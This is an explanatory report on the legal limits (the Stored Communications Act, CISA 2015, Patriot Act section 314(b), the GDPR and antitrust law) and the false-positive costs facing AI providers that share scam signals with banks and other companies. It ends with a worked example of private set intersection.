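The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits the user data that companies can disclose if they carry or store communications for the public. It protects the content of communications more strongly than account records. The table leaves out a separate rule for reports of child sexual abuse, as well as court orders and similar legal demands, which companies have to obey.

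| Information | To another company | To US police or another US public body |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and replies | With consent, or if needed to provide the service or protect the company's own rights or property | The same, or in an emergency; also to the police if the company came across evidence of a crime inadvertently |
| Records, such as a name, payment card or network address | Allowed | With consent, to protect the company's rights or property, or in an emergency |

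This division is awkward in fraud cases. OpenAI could give WhatsApp the phone number a scammer registered with, because that is an account record. The money mule's bank account number, which a bank could use to stop a payment, is more likely to appear in a prompt, where it counts as content. Providers' terms usually tell users that the company may share data to prevent fraud, and a court might accept this as consent. It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it for email and rented computer storage. Even if it doesn't, a provider must still follow its own privacy policy and state laws.

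The emergency exception lets a company disclose user data when it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The exception would have allowed OpenAI to report a threat it believed was urgent, but didn't require it to. OpenAI's new criteria may test the limits of the exception, because a provider that doesn't know when an attack might happen will find it harder to argue that the police need to know at once. The exception also covers only disclosures to US public bodies, so a provider that wants to warn the RCMP may have to rely on the user's consent or go through an American agency. It rarely helps with fraud, where the danger is usually to the victim's savings.

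The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies more freedom to share information about hacking. It lets them exchange threat information with the government and "among themselves", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It also limits their liability for sharing and, as the American Public Power Association notes, gives them some antitrust protection. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

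The 2015 law covers threats to computer systems and the data on them. An AI provider could use it to warn a company whose passwords a hacker had stolen. A phishing site would probably qualify as well, but a romance scammer who persuades a man to send money has not attacked any computer. The law also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so banning a user from ChatGPT for breaking its terms would not by itself allow OpenAI to share that user's data under the law.

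Companies also can't be sure how long the law will last. It lapsed in October 2025 and again on 30 January 2026. Four days later President Trump signed a renewal that ran to the end of September (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A further extension runs to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants to tie any long renewal to limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. If the law lapses again, companies can still share signals, but their lawyers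 will have to rely on older exceptions and may take longer to approve each disclosure.

Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act of 2001 protects banks from lawsuits when they tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Both banks have to register with the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, and keep the information confidential. Under FinCEN's guidance, the protection extends to information about the proceeds of fraud, so a victim's bank can ask the money mule's bank about the receiving account. AI providers and social media companies can't register. OpenAI could still send a bank a mule's account number, but without this protection, and the bank could not use section 314(b) to reply.

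### What changes under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, whether it comes from a prompt or an account record. A company needs a legal basis to share it. For scams this would usually be a "legitimate interest", which the company has to weigh against the interests of the person concerned. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, along with reporting possible crimes to the authorities. A provider therefore has good grounds to send a bank the details of one confirmed scammer, but much weaker grounds to send a list of everyone whose messages looked suspicious.

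Sharing a blacklist can also be restricted because companies can process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Regulators may apply this rule to suspected offences as well as convictions. In the Netherlands, for example, companies generally need a licence from the data protection authority to share a blacklist of suspected offenders. A fake investment site's web address is easier to share because it often doesn't identify a real person.

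The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself be such a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider that sent banks an automated "scam score". If a bank relied heavily on that score to close an account, the provider might share legal responsibility for the closure.

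### Whether rivals can share names without breaking competition law

Competition law gives companies another reason to be cautious. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse service to everyone on a common list, a person on it could argue that competitors had organised a boycott. Exchanging customer lists could also reveal each company's customers to its competitors, and staff who meet to discuss scammers could end up discussing prices or release dates.

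A narrow exchange carries much less risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and differs from data on prices or business plans. A scammer's phone number is similarly unlikely to help a rival set prices. Companies can reduce the risk further if each one investigates a signal and makes its own decision, as Lantern's participants must. This also protects innocent users, because other companies don't automatically repeat one company's mistake.

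The worry has grown since 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The alleged agreement is about how fast to improve a product, which is very different from a warning about a stolen key or a fake law firm, so the suit is weak evidence that sharing signals is illegal. It could still make companies' lawyers nervous about any contact between rivals, especially while the 2015 law's protection keeps coming up for renewal.

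Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey of antitrust experts, *AI & Antitrust*. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing scam signals. A regulator could state that companies may exchange web addresses, phone numbers and payment accounts connected with confirmed scams, as long as each company decides separately what to do about them.

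### What a shared mistake costs

Even a very accurate check names many innocent people when a provider applies it to everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider screens 100 million accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent users. Nearly all the users are innocent, so the number of mistakes is about:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000

If the provider passes on every flag, it names about 100,000 innocent people to other firms as suspected scammers. If 10,000 of the accounts belong to real scammers and the check catches 80 per cent of them, the list also includes 8,000 scammers, and about 93 per cent of the people on it are innocent.

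Human review removes most of these mistakes with a modest amount of work. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all 108,000 flags would take 18,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. If the reviewers recognised every scammer and cleared 95 per cent of the innocent users, 13,000 people would remain on the list, 5,000 of them innocent. The list would still be unfit for automatic action, since more than a third of the people on it would be innocent.

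Sharing data also means that one mistake can affect a person's accounts at several companies. If the provider sent the reviewed list to five companies, and each had 40 per cent of the people on it as customers, the 5,000 innocent people would have 10,000 accounts at risk between them. Losing a chatbot account is usually an inconvenience, but someone whose bank closes their account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and other banks that received the warning may turn them away.

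In Britain's fraud database, run by Cifas, a fraud marker can stay on a person's record for up to six years and make it hard to open a bank account or get a loan. Because the consequences are so serious, Cifas requires its members to have enough evidence to report the matter to the police with confidence. An AI provider that shares names with banks should meet a similar standard, which is higher than the standard it needs to ban a user.

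When a provider wrongly reports a user, a later correction may not undo the damage. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's automated system flagged the pictures as child abuse material, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his email, his photographs and the phone number he had through Google.

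Appeals against an AI provider's ban have the same weakness. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If it had shared each banned user's name immediately, it would have had to send every recipient up to 42,000 corrections, and none would have covered wrongly banned users who never appealed.

Remedies vary by country. In Britain, a person with a wrong marker can complain to the company that filed it, then to Cifas, and in many cases to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Under the GDPR, people can ask what data a company holds about them, have errors corrected, and complain to a regulator. A company that corrects or deletes data normally has to tell everyone it sent the data to. But companies can withhold some information if revealing it would harm an investigation, so an innocent person may not learn which company raised the suspicion.

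Americans can dispute errors in the reports that banks buy from consumer reporting agencies. It is less clear whether they could dispute a warning from an AI provider. A bank can often close an account without giving a detailed reason, and a customer who doesn't know about the warning can't challenge it.

Providers can avoid some of these mistakes by sharing details of the scam instead of the user's identity. To protect Date Bait's victims, a bank needs the receiving account number, but not the name of the person who typed it into ChatGPT.

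### How two firms can compare lists without showing them

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Exchanging hashes of phone numbers would not keep the other entries private. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculated a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds and recover the whole list.

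In a common version of private set intersection, each company also does a secret calculation. In this small example, an AI provider and a bank each have two suspicious phone numbers, one of which is on both lists. After every calculation, they divide the result by 47 and keep only the remainder.

1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each phone number into a code. The provider's codes are 2 and 3, and the bank's are 2 and 4.
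2. The provider raises its codes to a secret power, 3, which gives 8 and 27. It sends these to the bank.
3. The bank raises them to its own secret power, 5, which gives 9 and 42. It returns them in the same order.
4. The bank also raises its own codes to the power of 5, which gives 32 and 37, and sends those.
5. The provider raises these to the power of 3, which gives 9 and 34.
6. The provider sees a 9 in both results, so its first phone number is also on the bank's list.

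The method works because the two powers can be applied in either order. For example, (2³)⁵ and (2⁵)³ both equal 2¹⁵. The provider can't tell which phone number produced the 34, because it doesn't know the bank's secret power. Anyone could guess the powers in this example, but real systems use numbers that are meant to be too large to guess. Google has used a form of the method since 2019 to tell people whether their passwords have appeared in a leak.

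In this setup, only the provider learns about the match. If the bank needs to act instead, the companies can swap roles. Another version reveals only the number of matching entries, so providers could use it to estimate how many cases they miss without naming anyone. Rivals could also compare lists of suspects without revealing their other customers to each other, which would ease some of the concern about competition.

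The method does not correct wrong entries. Suppose the provider compared its unreviewed list of 100,000 innocent people with the bank's full customer list, and 40,000 were on both. The other 60,000 names would stay hidden, which benefits those people. But the bank would learn the names of the 40,000 who were its customers, and they are the only people on the list whose accounts it could close.

A match is still personal data. The bank learns from it that a customer has used a particular AI service and that the provider suspects them, so the companies need the same legal basis as before. A dishonest participant could also fill its list with millions of guessed phone numbers to find out who is on the other company's list. Limits on the size and frequency of searches make this harder, and an auditor could check that the entries come from real cases.

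The two entries also have to be identical. Companies can agree on a standard format for phone numbers, but they will not find a match if a scammer gives ChatGPT one number and the bank another.
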